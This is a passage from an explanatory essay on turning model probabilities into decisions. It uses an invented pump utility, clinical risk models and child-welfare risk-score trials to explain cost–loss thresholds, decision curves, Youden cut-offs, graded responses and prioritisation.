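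The main example is a model built at Hospital A to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds that the probabilities are wrong for its patients and recalibrates the model. The probabilities are wrong because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital B's method is unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong even at Hospital B.

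Knowing why a model's estimates are off can also help hospitals that have never tested it. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a model that overstated the risk of delirium in intensive care, possibly because hospitals differed in how they sedated patients. A hospital could compare its sedation practice with that of the hospitals where the model was built, without waiting for its own study. This matters because about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds, and most could never collect enough cases to recalibrate a model themselves.

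The case for adjusting sooner is that people are relying on the wrong figures in the meantime. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) discusses an American heart-risk calculator that substantially overstates risk. Guidelines recommended statins for people with a ten-year risk above 7.5%, so the error meant too many people would take them. Mishra and colleagues agree that finding and fixing the cause is best, but say this isn't always possible, especially when two populations differ fundamentally.

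They also show that the adjustment can focus on the estimates that affect decisions. If staff act when an estimate is above a fixed threshold, the most useful recalibrated versions of a model, among those that keep the same ranking, are correct at that threshold. Their method therefore gives more weight to cases near the threshold. This makes the adjustment less precise, because cases further away count for less.

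The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration after someone has looked into the cause, and think even a partial explanation helps. The second-year pumps are a good argument for at least a quick look, because an automatic correction from 85% to 12% would have stopped the repairs that produced the 12%. The utility can check fairly quickly whether crews acted on the estimates, anyone changed the definition of a failure, or a sensor has broken. If none of these explains the error, it makes sense to adjust the figures and keep looking for the cause.

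How long the utility can reasonably spend checking depends on whether the error affects which pumps crews visit. The silent year showed a real error at 85%, where only 70% of the pumps failed. But both figures are far above the 15% cut-off, so correcting the estimate wouldn't change any visits. If pumps at 20% were really failing only 10% of the time, crews would make unnecessary visits every month until somebody corrected the figure.

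## Setting the probability at which to act

The invented utility's 15% alert cut-off is the cost of a planned repair ($3,000) divided by the cost of a failure ($20,000). This assumes for now that a planned repair always prevents the failure.

Suppose 100 pumps each have a 10% chance of failing this month. Repairing them all costs $300,000. If crews leave them alone, about 10 will fail, at a cost of $200,000, so waiting is cheaper. If each pump has a 20% chance of failing, the repairs still cost $300,000 but the failures would cost $400,000, so crews should make the repairs. The two options cost the same when the chance of failure is 15%.

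The general rule follows in the same way. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting prevents, and p the probability of the event. Acting costs C every time. Not acting costs L if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, which is pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the action threshold, the probability above which acting costs less, on average, than not acting. For the pumps it is 3,000/20,000, or 15%.

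Repairs don't always work. If a repair prevents only a share e of the failures, the average cost of acting rises to C + (1 − e)pL, and acting pays when

p > C/(eL)

If repairs prevent three failures in four, the threshold for repairing a pump is $3,000/(0.75 × $20,000), or 20%. In the silent year, this would have changed the right decision for a group of 200 pumps. Their predictions averaged 20%, and 36 of them (18%) failed. Repairing all 200 would have cost $600,000. That would have avoided $720,000 in failures if every repair worked, but only $540,000 if three in four worked, a loss of $60,000.

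*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example. A drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, but 1% of the people who take it have a side effect that is just as bad. The drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

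### Why 50% isn't special

It is tempting to act when an event is more likely than not. But 50% is the right threshold only when acting costs half as much as the loss it prevents. Here is what four policies would have cost the utility in the silent year, if every repair worked:

| Policy | Planned repairs | Failures left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planned repairs | 0 | 240 | $4.80 million |
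| Repair above 50% | 140 | 154 | $3.50 million |
| Repair above 15% | 480 | 72 | $2.88 million |
| Repair every pump every month | 6,000 | 0 | $18.00 million |

A 15% threshold saves $1.92 million a year compared with no planned repairs. A 50% threshold saves only $1.30 million.

The 15% policy is the cheapest even though 312 of its 480 repairs go to pumps that would have kept running. Each of those repairs wastes $3,000, while each of the other 168 saves $17,000 (the cost of a failure minus the cost of the repair). The utility would break even at about 5.7 false alerts for every true one, and it has fewer than 2. This is worth explaining to crews who are tired of finding healthy pumps. For the same reason, a hospital may reasonably keep a sepsis alert that is usually wrong, provided that checking a patient is quick.

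### From drying raisins to treating patients

Meteorologists call the rule the cost–loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to a 1922 paper by Ångström, while *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). Richardson collects some estimates of C/L from real businesses, all far below 50%: 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for orchards, 1–12% for loading fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter.

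Because these ratios differ, people should respond differently to the same forecast. A 10% chance of bad weather is a good reason to protect the raisins, but not to send out the gritting lorries. A yes-or-no forecast can't serve both decisions. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single AI forecast with a set of many forecasts, which gives users a probability. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, the single forecast was worth using only for people with a cost–loss ratio between 6% and 56%, while the set was worth using for ratios between 1% and 71%.

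A supplier that sells an alert with a fixed cut-off has in effect chosen the same cost–loss ratio for all its customers, so the utility should ask for the probabilities as well.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows doctors how to derive thresholds from the benefits and risks of a treatment, and allows for testing first. *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance* (Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball, 2025) gives a similar condition for machines. Acting on a model's alerts saves money if the share of alerts that are right is higher than the cost of maintenance divided by the cost of a failure. The pumps easily meet this condition, because 35% of the alerts are right and the cost ratio is 15%.

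That condition can rule out a bad system, but it can't show that the cut-off is in the right place. Suppose the utility also repaired 500 of the pumps at 1%, of which about 7 would have failed. About 18% of all repairs would still go to failing pumps, so the alerts would still meet the condition. But the extra repairs would cost $1.5 million and prevent only $140,000 in failure costs. Each repair has to be worth its own cost, so the decision to repair a pump should depend on that pump's probability of failure.

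### Net benefit and decision curves

Many organisations can't put a price on their losses. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) avoids this problem by starting from the threshold, which already implies how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10%, and so regards missing a cancer as 9 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

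Net benefit uses this ratio to subtract the harm of false alerts from the benefit of true ones. With n predictions and a threshold of t, it is

net benefit = (true alerts)/n − (false alerts)/n × t/(1 − t)

For the pumps at 15%, the net benefit is 168/6,000 − 312/6,000 × 0.15/0.85, or 0.0188 true alerts per prediction. The model is as valuable as one that found about 19 failing pumps in every 1,000 predictions with no false alerts. Over the year that comes to 113 pumps, which at $17,000 each gives the $1.92 million. Repairing no pumps has a net benefit of 0, and repairing every pump every month has a net benefit of −0.129, a loss of $13.2 million.

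A decision curve plots net benefit for a range of thresholds, next to the results of acting on every case and on none. These are some points on the utility's curve, treating each prediction as equal to its group's average:

| Threshold | Predictions above it | Failures among them | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of repairing every pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 480 | 168 | 0.0274 | 0.0283 |
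| 15% | 480 | 168 | 0.0188 | −0.129 |
| 50% | 140 | 86 | 0.0053 | −0.920 |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | −0.0050 | −3.800 |

The model is worth using at thresholds of 15% and 50%. If a repair cost $240, the threshold would be 1.2%, and the utility would do better to repair everything. If a repair cost $16,000, the threshold would be 80%, and the utility would do better to repair nothing.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains both results. A model beats acting on nobody exactly when the event rate among the cases above the threshold is higher than the threshold. At a threshold of 80%, the model selects the pumps it gives an 85% chance of failing, but only 70% of them failed, so the repairs lose money. A model beats acting on everybody exactly when the event rate among the cases below the threshold is lower than the threshold. At 1.2%, the model leaves out pumps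 it gives a 1% chance of failing, but 1.3% of them failed, so the utility should have repaired them too. Both failures are calibration errors, so the utility may be able to fix them by recalibrating the model instead of buying a better one.

Hoessly shows the same thing in data on seriously ill hospital patients. At thresholds between roughly 10% and 23%, a simple model that used only age and blood pressure did worse than treating everyone, because the patients it left untreated had an event rate above the threshold.

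Researchers disagree about how much the uncertainty in these curves matters. Hoessly advises showing it. Vickers and colleagues answer that someone choosing between two bus routes should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. That seems right for a choice the utility has to make today. But if the utility can wait, or if the better option is expensive to install, it can use the uncertainty to decide whether to collect more data first, and Vickers and colleagues accept that use.

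### When a wrong probability costs money

The model's error at 85% costs the utility nothing, because the true rate is also far above the threshold. When an error moves a case across the threshold, the harm depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. Repairing a pump with a true risk of p wastes C − pL on average. If the model estimates a risk of 16%, the unnecessary repair wastes $200 when the true risk is 14% and $2,800 when it is 1%.

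Some errors are large enough to push almost everyone over the threshold. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts large aneurysms in the heart arteries of children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The developers had added extra copies of the rare cases in training, and the model predicted about 18 times as many aneurysms as there were. After they shifted all the probabilities down, the predicted total was right. The model then did better than treating every child or none at thresholds from 1% to 28%. Above 28% it was no better than treating none, and its highest probabilities were still too high, as we would expect from Hoessly's result.

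A bad threshold can also make a bad model look good. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) considers an effective treatment that costs almost nothing, so everyone should have it. If a health service sets a high threshold for giving it, a model that exaggerates risk will do more good than an accurate one, because more people will get the treatment. The right response is to lower the threshold. If a utility's crews are missing failures and it instead asks its supplier to "turn the numbers up", it will no longer know what the numbers mean.

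### Cut-offs that ignore the costs

Statistical software can pick a cut-off from past data without taking into account how harmful each kind of error would be. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows what can result, using the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant.

An estimated 95% of women with a missed cancer will die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is found, so surgery spares 80 in every 100 women with cancer from severe harm. It causes severe complications in 5 of every 100 women whose tumour is benign. The threshold probability of cancer for operating is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

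In their data, 41% of the women had cancer. Their figures imply these results for 1,000 such women:

| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | Cancers missed | Unnecessary operations | Women who die or become severely ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Harms and benefits | 8 | 230 | 80 |
| 31% | Fewest errors | 49 | 89 | 105 |
| 41% | Share of women with cancer | 70 | 71 | 121 |
| 50% | Default | 98 | 59 | 143 |

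Using the cut-off with the fewest errors harms 25 more women than using the 6% threshold, because counting errors gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary operation.

The Youden index, a popular way to choose cut-offs, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of cases without the event that get no alert. The software picks the cut-off with the highest value. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this method implicitly sets the costs according to the base rate. For a calibrated model, the chosen threshold is the base rate. With the pumps' base rate of 4%, the index would count one missed failure as equal to 24 false alerts. In a newer fleet where 1% fail, it would count one as equal to 99, even though the prices of repairs and failures are the same. *Ensemble machine learning prediction and variable importance analysis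 of 5-year mortality* reports a similar result for heart surgery, where the index put the cut-off close to the average death rate for every type of operation.

*Machine learning model for intravenous immunoglobulin resistance in Kawasaki disease* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which children won't respond to the standard treatment and may need stronger drugs from the start. In the main group, 12.9% of children were resistant. The Youden index gave a cut-off of 14.9%, which is almost the same as the utility's 15% but wasn't based on the harm of the drugs or of delay.

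At that cut-off, the model identified 64.8% of resistant children and correctly classified 60.6% of the others as not resistant. At the main group's base rate, about 20% of the children above the cut-off and 8% of those below it would be resistant. By Hoessly's test, the cut-off therefore makes sense only if the right threshold is between 8% and 20%. This means that the benefit of the stronger drugs to a resistant child would have to be about 4 to 12 times their harm to another child. If the ratio is higher, doctors would do better to give the drugs to every child, and if it is lower, to none. Zhang and colleagues do advise caution, and recommend the cut-off as a reference rather than a strict rule for treatment.

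Cut-offs chosen from data can also be unstable. *Development and validation of a predictive model for severe radiation-induced esophagitis* used the Youden index to set a 13% cut-off for predicting a complication of lung cancer treatment, but only 17 of the 105 patients had the complication. Another 105 patients could easily have produced a different cut-off.

Smits accepts that the index can suit screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor and a missed case is serious. A low threshold would make sense there anyway, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed case. When developers don't yet know how much harm each kind of error does, Smits thinks they don't need a cut-off.

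### Costs that are uncertain or disputed

Staff can often decide whether to act without knowing the costs precisely. If a pump failure could cost from $12,000 to $30,000, the threshold is between 25% at the low cost and 10% at the high cost. In the silent year, the choice of threshold within that range changed the decision only for the 200 predictions around 20%. Repairing those pumps would lose $168,000 if each failure costs $12,000 and save $480,000 if each costs $30,000, so the utility should repair them unless the low figure is much more likely.

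When there are no prices to work from, Wynants and colleagues suggest asking how many false alarms people would accept to find one true case, and getting a lowest and a highest answer. Someone who would accept 16 unnecessary operations to find one ovarian cancer has a threshold of 1/17, or 6%. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends basing this ratio on common medical practice, which is easy but assumes that common practice is sensible. If a model is best across the whole range of answers, staff can adopt it without settling on one, but they will still need a threshold to act on.

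Sometimes experts can't agree on a threshold even with plenty of data. Mishra and colleagues calculate that the 7.5% threshold for statins in the 2013 American heart guidelines implies that the drugs' benefit to someone who would otherwise have heart disease is about 12 times their harm to someone who wouldn't. A later American task force set a higher threshold, and Wynants and colleagues cite analyses that found the current one still too low.

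The threshold is harder to set when one party pays for the action and another bears the loss. Suppose that half the $20,000 cost of a pump failure falls on flooded neighbours. A manager who counts only the utility's own $10,000 will set the threshold at 30% and stop repairing the pumps with an estimated 20% risk of failure. In the silent year, this would have saved the utility $240,000 and cost the neighbours $360,000. The policy is bad even though the manager's arithmetic is correct. Whoever sets the threshold should list everyone who bears a loss, including people who have no say in the decision. In hospitals this includes other patients. Wynants and colleagues point out that false alarms do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay treatment for people who need it.

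### Rare disasters

Suppose one of the utility's pumps protects a treatment works, and its failure would cause $5 million of damage. If a repair costs $3,000, the threshold is 0.06%. Pumps in the model's lowest-risk group fail 1.3% of the time, so no estimate it gives is likely to justify leaving this pump alone. The utility also couldn't check an estimate that low, because if the true risk were 0.05%, even 6,000 predictions would produce only about three failures. The model is no use for this decision, so the utility should service the pump on a fixed schedule or buy a standby.

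The rule also assumes that only the long-run average matters. That is reasonable for an operator with 500 pumps, but a single failure could ruin a village with one pump and little money. Richardson replaces money with a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person deciding, which economists call utility. If losing $20,000 would hurt the village as much as losing $40,000 would hurt a big company, and the repair is still an ordinary expense, the village's threshold is 7.5%.

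Any probability threshold for acting implies a value for the disaster, though some people will object to putting a number on it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, use the example of a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a city before a hurricane. The loss includes human suffering, but they argue that it needs a numerical value if anyone is to measure what the forecast is worth. A governor who evacuates at 10% and not at 9% has valued the loss at about ten times the cost of evacuation, even without choosing a number for it. It's better to state that value so that people can argue with it.

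### When a false alarm wrongs someone

Unlike repairing a pump unnecessarily, refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it or investigating an innocent family wrongs the people affected.

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $10,000 on a default. Refusing is better for the lender when the risk of default is above 1,000/(1,000 + 10,000), or about 9%. But of every 11 applicants refused at exactly that risk, 10 would have repaid, and the lender's calculation leaves out what they lose. If a refusal costs an applicant who would have repaid $1,500, including that loss raises the threshold to 2,500/(2,500 + 10,000), or 20%.

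Adding the applicant's loss improves the calculation, but I doubt it settles the matter.

The rule adds up gains and losses across different people, so it can justify harming a few applicants or families to benefit others. Patients can at least weigh the gains and losses for themselves, and Wynants and colleagues argue that a calibrated probability lets patients set their own thresholds, but a family facing a child-welfare investigation has no such choice.

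A threshold that does good overall can still do harm within a group. Hoessly shows that even a calibrated model can have a lower net benefit in a subgroup than treating everyone or no one. The Allegheny score tracks hospital visits for injury less closely for Black children than for others, so the same threshold may not be equally justified for both groups. The county would have to check the results for each group separately.

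Staff can act at a lower probability if the first response is lighter, because a mistake then does less harm. Wynants and colleagues note that a doctor needs a higher risk to justify invasive surgery than to justify an MRI scan. Similarly, a lender could ask for another payslip before refusing a loan, and a child-welfare office could offer a family help before opening an investigation. But a family may not feel free to refuse help from an office that can also investigate it, and the calculation should include the harm from that pressure.

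## Acting on moderate probabilities

A moderate probability is too high to ignore but too low to justify the full response immediately. Staff who must choose between acting fully and doing nothing may see little use in it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found this reaction among teams of child-welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

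The county had recently introduced a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of being removed from home within two years. The county chose at random which teams could see the score. The researchers transcribed recordings of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals. For each referral, the team reviewed the family's history and the new report and reached a first view. Teams with access then looked up the score before making a final decision.

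Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but gave little weight to those in between. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". A team that was unsure about a complicated case looked up the score, got an 8 and felt it didn't help. The rules did not let teams defer a decision, so they wanted a score that clearly favored one decision.

When a score contradicted their view, workers usually found a reason to discount it. They thought the tool put too much weight on a family's past or on factors such as alcohol, and that it missed recent events such as a divorce. They were right that the tool didn't use the new report. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after a high score, and no clear link overall between scores and investigations. The recordings come from one county in the tool's early days, when few workers knew how the tool worked, so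 workers' habits may have changed since.

### What a middling score can tell staff

The scores are ranks, like those in Allegheny County, but the workers seem to have read the middle of the scale as "could go either way". A score below 9 meant less than a 5% chance of removal, so an 8 was a low probability. Even a 20, the top score, meant a moderate probability of 35%. The screen showed these percentages, but workers discussed only the scores. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found the same habit in another Colorado county, where a 15 meant 14% and a 20 meant 48%.

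Staff can reasonably ignore an estimate that can't change the decision. If a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, state law requires an investigation whether the child scores 8 or 12. A team that has just read a family's long history also shouldn't treat a high score as new evidence, because the score mostly summarizes that history.

Ignoring moderate estimates wastes information when the estimate differs from what staff expected. For example, a score of 8 is a reason to think again about a family whose history seemed troubling. It also wastes information when the threshold for action is moderate. At the invented utility, a planner who waited for an extreme figure would pass over the pumps with estimates of 20% and 40%, which had 82 of the silent year's 240 failures.

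*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) proposes judging a forecast by whether farmers who understand it change their decisions. By that test, the Douglas County tool achieved little, but a score can improve decisions even if staff don't follow it. In Grimon and Mills's trial of 4,681 children, teams could see the score for randomly chosen families. Teams with the score investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones. Yet children in the families whose scores were visible later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. That difference alone could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but a combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved (p = 0.046).

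The gains were greatest in complex referrals, including those where the team had said it was unsure. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new report.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County with 4,752 referrals. Supervisors who saw the risk score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk but changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The benefit seems to have come from acting on the highest scores, though the trial doesn't show whether better use of the middle scores would have helped more.

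### A $400 inspection

Unlike the Douglas County teams, the utility's planners can have a mechanic inspect a pump for $400 before deciding whether to repair it. The inspection finds 90% of developing failures but wrongly flags 10% of sound pumps. As before, a repair costs $3,000 and always works, and a failure costs $20,000.

If a pump has a probability p of failing, the average costs are:

- Do nothing: 20,000p
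- Repair at once: 3,000
- Inspect, then repair only if the mechanic finds a fault: 700 + 4,400p

The last formula starts with the $400 fee. A failing pump adds a $3,000 repair if the mechanic finds the fault (90%) or a $20,000 failure if not (10%), which is $4,700 on average. A sound pump adds an unnecessary repair 10% of the time, or $300 on average. The total is 400 + 4,700p + 300(1 − p), which simplifies to 700 + 4,400p.

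| Probability of failure | Do nothing | Inspect first | Repair at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $400 | $788 | $3,000 |
| 15% | $3,000 | $1,360 | $3,000 |
| 30% | $6,000 | $2,020 | $3,000 |
| 70% | $14,000 | $3,780 | $3,000 |

Doing nothing is cheapest below about 4.5%, inspecting is cheapest from there to about 52%, and repairing at once is cheapest above that. Doctors use the same three zones when they choose between no treatment, a test and immediate treatment.

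Here is what happens to 100 pumps that each have a 30% chance of failing:

| | Will fail if left alone | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic finds a fault | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Mechanic clears the pump | 3 | 63 | 66 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If the mechanic finds a fault, the probability of failure rises from 30% to 27/34, or 79%, and if the mechanic clears the pump, the probability falls to 3/66, or 4.5%. These are on opposite sides of the 15% threshold for repair, so the inspection result determines whether the utility repairs the pump. The 100 inspections cost $40,000, the 34 repairs cost $102,000 and the three missed failures cost $60,000. The total is $202,000, compared with $300,000 for repairing every pump.

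The inspection saves the most, $1,640, at 15%, where repairing and doing nothing cost the same. It saves $980 at 30% and only $100 at 50%. If the utility has too few mechanics to inspect every pump in the middle zone but enough crews to repair the ones they don't inspect, the mechanics should start with the pumps near 15% rather than the riskiest ones.

In the silent year, the middle zone would have included the 340 predictions at 20% and 40%. Inspecting those pumps first would have cost about $600,000, compared with $1.02 million for repairing them all. The year's total cost would have fallen from $2.88 million to about $2.46 million, and crews would have made about 240 planned repairs instead of 480.

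These savings depend on how much the inspection adds to the information the model used. If the mechanic only checks the same vibration readings, the inspection may find far fewer of the faults that matter. At a detection rate of 60%, inspecting a pump at 30% would cost $3,550 on average, so the utility would do better to repair it at once. A perfect inspection would let the utility repair only the 30 failing pumps in the example, which saves $2,100 per pump before the fee, so no inspection of a pump at 30% is worth more than that.

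### Lighter responses

A repair and an inspection aren't the only choices. The utility could also use some of these responses, with invented costs:

| Response | Cost | Average saving if the pump would have failed | Pays above | Easy to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take readings every day | $40 | $4,000 | 1% | Yes |
| Order the spare part | $100 | $2,000 | 5% | Yes |
| Run the pump at lower load | $500 | $5,000 | 10% | Yes |
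| Put a standby pump on site | $1,000 | $8,000 | 12.5% | Yes |
| Repair | $3,000 | $20,000 | 15% | No |

Each threshold (again the cost divided by the saving) compares the response with doing nothing, so it doesn't show which response is best. For a pump at 30%, ordering the part is worth the money, but it saves only $500 on average, while an inspection saves $3,980. The responses also overlap, so a standby pump adds little once a crew has made the repair. Combining responses is most useful when the mechanic can't come for several days. The utility could reduce the load and order the part immediately, then cancel both if the mechanic finds nothing wrong with the pump.

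A response that is easy to undo can start at a lower probability, as a lighter one can. A response that takes time to arrange may also have to start early. If a part takes two weeks to arrive, a planner who orders it only when the pump is due for repair may get it after the pump fails. Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues therefore treat ordering a component and fitting it as separate decisions in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*. Ordering too late risks a delay, and ordering too early means paying to store the part.

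Child-welfare offices sometimes have a lighter response too. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States that could assign families to a less intrusive assessment. For technical reasons, teams could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. When they could see the score, teams opened fewer low-risk cases and assigned more of the cases they opened to the less intrusive assessment. The effects were small and faded over time. Vaithianathan's research centre develops such tools, but these results are not especially favourable to them.

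Weather services use graded warnings on a much larger scale. Since 2011, Britain's Met Office has based its warnings on the weather's expected impact, according to *Met Office Weather Warnings* (Clements, 2025). The yellow, amber and red levels reflect both how likely severe weather is and how much harm it could do (Araullo, 2026, *UK storm warnings plunge 61% as home insurance premiums ease*). In the winter of 2025–26, the Met Office issued or amended 204 yellow warnings, 25 amber and only one red.

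People seem to respond to the middle level. In Met Office surveys, 90% of those who knew about an amber warning for Storm Amy in October 2025 took action, such as securing loose items or preparing for a power cut, as did 95% of those who knew about the red warning for Storm Éowyn in January 2025. But people reported their own actions after each storm, and the surveys don't compare coloured warnings with a single alert. They also leave out yellow warnings, which people may find easiest to ignore.

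### Waiting for the next estimate

Waiting can be better than acting even when the probability is above the action threshold. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost–loss rule to cover this choice. In its example, the organiser of an outdoor event on Saturday can cancel on Thursday, or wait for a better forecast on Friday and cancel then at a higher cost.

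Suppose cancelling costs $1,500 on Thursday and $2,000 on Friday, and bad weather would cost $10,000. Thursday's forecast gives a 30% chance of bad weather. That is twice the threshold of 15%, so the basic rule says to cancel. But the organiser knows that Friday's forecast will give either 80% (one chance in three) or 5% (two chances in three). The average cost of waiting is

1/3 × $2,000 + 2/3 × 5% × $10,000 = $1,000

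The first part is the cost of cancelling on Friday after a bad forecast. The second is the cost of going ahead after a good forecast and being unlucky. Waiting saves $500 on average. If Friday's forecast were certain to be 30% again, waiting would have no benefit and would raise the cancellation fee to $2,000.

So the organiser needs to know how much the forecast is likely to change, as well as what it is now. If cancelling costs the same on both days, the organiser never has a reason to cancel early. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021) report in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* that, in tests on real temperature forecasts, the extended rule led to better decisions than three simpler ones in most settings. The same researchers suggest a simpler aid in *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (2025). Forecasters could tell users how often the later forecast turns out better,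 such as 9 times out of 10.

Pumps are harder than Saturday events because a pump can fail while the planner waits. Return to the 100 pumps at 30%, and suppose new sensor data will soon provide a free estimate that separates failing pumps from sound ones as well as the inspection does. If the risk is steady, about 8 of the pumps will fail within a week:

| Choice | Average cost per pump |
|---|---|
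| Wait one day for the new estimate | $1,800 |
| Inspect now | $2,020 |
| Wait a week for the new estimate | $2,840 |
| Repair now | $3,000 |

Waiting beats inspecting only if the new estimate arrives within about two days. A new estimate from the same sensors will probably be less accurate than an inspection, which makes waiting even less attractive. The utility can check its prediction log to see how much estimates usually change between updates. If pumps given a 30% estimate nearly always get about 30% again, waiting has no benefit.

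### Ten pumps at 30%

A pump with a 30% chance of failing within the month will probably keep working. But if ten such pumps fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, and the average number of failures is three. A manager who reads ten separate reports of "probably fine" could easily miss this. The utility should plan for about three failures, and five spare parts would be enough 95% of the time.

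Shared causes change these figures. Suppose all ten pumps have seals from the same delivery, and there is a one-in-four chance that the batch is faulty. Each pump has a 75% chance of failing if it is and 15% if it isn't, so the risk for each is still 30%:

| | Average failures | At least one failure | Six or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps fail independently | 3 | 97% | 5% |
| Possible faulty batch | 3 | 85% | 23% |
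| All fail together or none do | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The average is three in every row, but the possibility of a faulty batch makes a very bad month almost five times as likely, so five spares are no longer enough. The average repair bill does not reflect this danger if harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it would if six broken pumps left a town without water.

A shared cause also makes evidence about one pump useful for the others. If the first pump fails, the chance that the batch is faulty rises from 25% to 62.5%, and the risk for each of the other nine rises from 30% to 52.5%, which is just high enough to justify repairing them without an inspection. It might be better still for the utility to test a leftover seal from the same delivery, since one test would help with all ten decisions. The model's separate percentages can't show whether the risks have a common cause, so someone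 has to ask what the pumps have in common.

Moderate risks also add up over time. A pump with a 12% risk of failure each month stays below the 15% threshold for repair, but it has a 78% chance of failing within a year. If a repair would keep it sound for the whole year, spending $3,000 would avoid an average loss of about $15,700. Kamariotis and colleagues similarly criticise a common maintenance rule that compares the cost of replacing a component with the risk of failure before the next decision, because it leaves out everything after that. They suggest testing different thresholds on past cases to find the one with the lowest long-run cost.

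### When there are too few crews

If the utility can't make every worthwhile repair, it has to decide which pumps come first. Probability alone is a poor guide, because it leaves out how much a failure would cost and whether a repair would prevent it. The avoidable loss is the probability of failure, multiplied by the cost of a failure and by the share of failures that a repair prevents:

| Pump | Probability | Cost of failure | Failures prevented by repair | Avoidable loss | Saving after $3,000 repair |
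|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $5,000 | 90% | $3,150 | $150 |
| B | 30% | $20,000 | 90% | $5,400 | $2,400 |
| C | 20% | $60,000 | 90% | $10,800 | $7,800 |
| D | 60% | $20,000 | 20% | $2,400 | −$600 |

If a crew with time for two repairs chose by probability, it would repair A and D, and the utility would lose $450. Repairing B and C would save $10,200. D may have a cracked casing that a repair can't fix, so it needs a standby or a replacement.

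If some repairs take longer than others, the utility should compare savings per day of crew time. If C takes four days and each of the others takes one, a crew could repair four pumps like B in those four days and save $9,600 instead of $7,800.

The same reasoning may explain why child-welfare workers in Grimon and Mills's trial didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have done little to reduce their risk of removal, even though that risk was high.

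Ranking people by risk can be a bad way to choose whom to help. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed trials in which more than 53,000 New York college students either did or didn't get reminders to renew their financial aid. In one year, reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%. The researchers then estimated the effect of reminding only half the students. Choosing those least likely to apply did very poorly. The best policy gave priority to students with a middling chance of applying and put those with a low chance last, and it achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

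A text message may be enough for a student who was nearly going to apply anyway, but not for one who has dropped out. Other responses could show a different pattern. A pump repair, for example, may work just as well at a 70% risk of failure as at 30%, so the utility needs its own evidence on which repairs prevent failures. Athey and colleagues had randomised trials, but their direct estimates of who would benefit were still noisy, and a simpler method that started from each student's predicted chance of applying did better. The utility could likewise start with the model's probability and an engineer's rough estimate of what a repair would achieve, then correct that estimate as repair records build up.

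## Training staff to read, check and act

A threshold helps planners at the invented utility only if they know how far to trust the figure they compare with it. In the silent year, pumps given an 85% probability of failure failed only 70% of the time. Planners could learn to discount the figure by watching what happens to the pumps, or someone could tell them to discount it. People learn such corrections quickly when they see the outcome of every case straight away, but planners rarely see outcomes that quickly or completely.

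### Learning how far to trust a stated confidence

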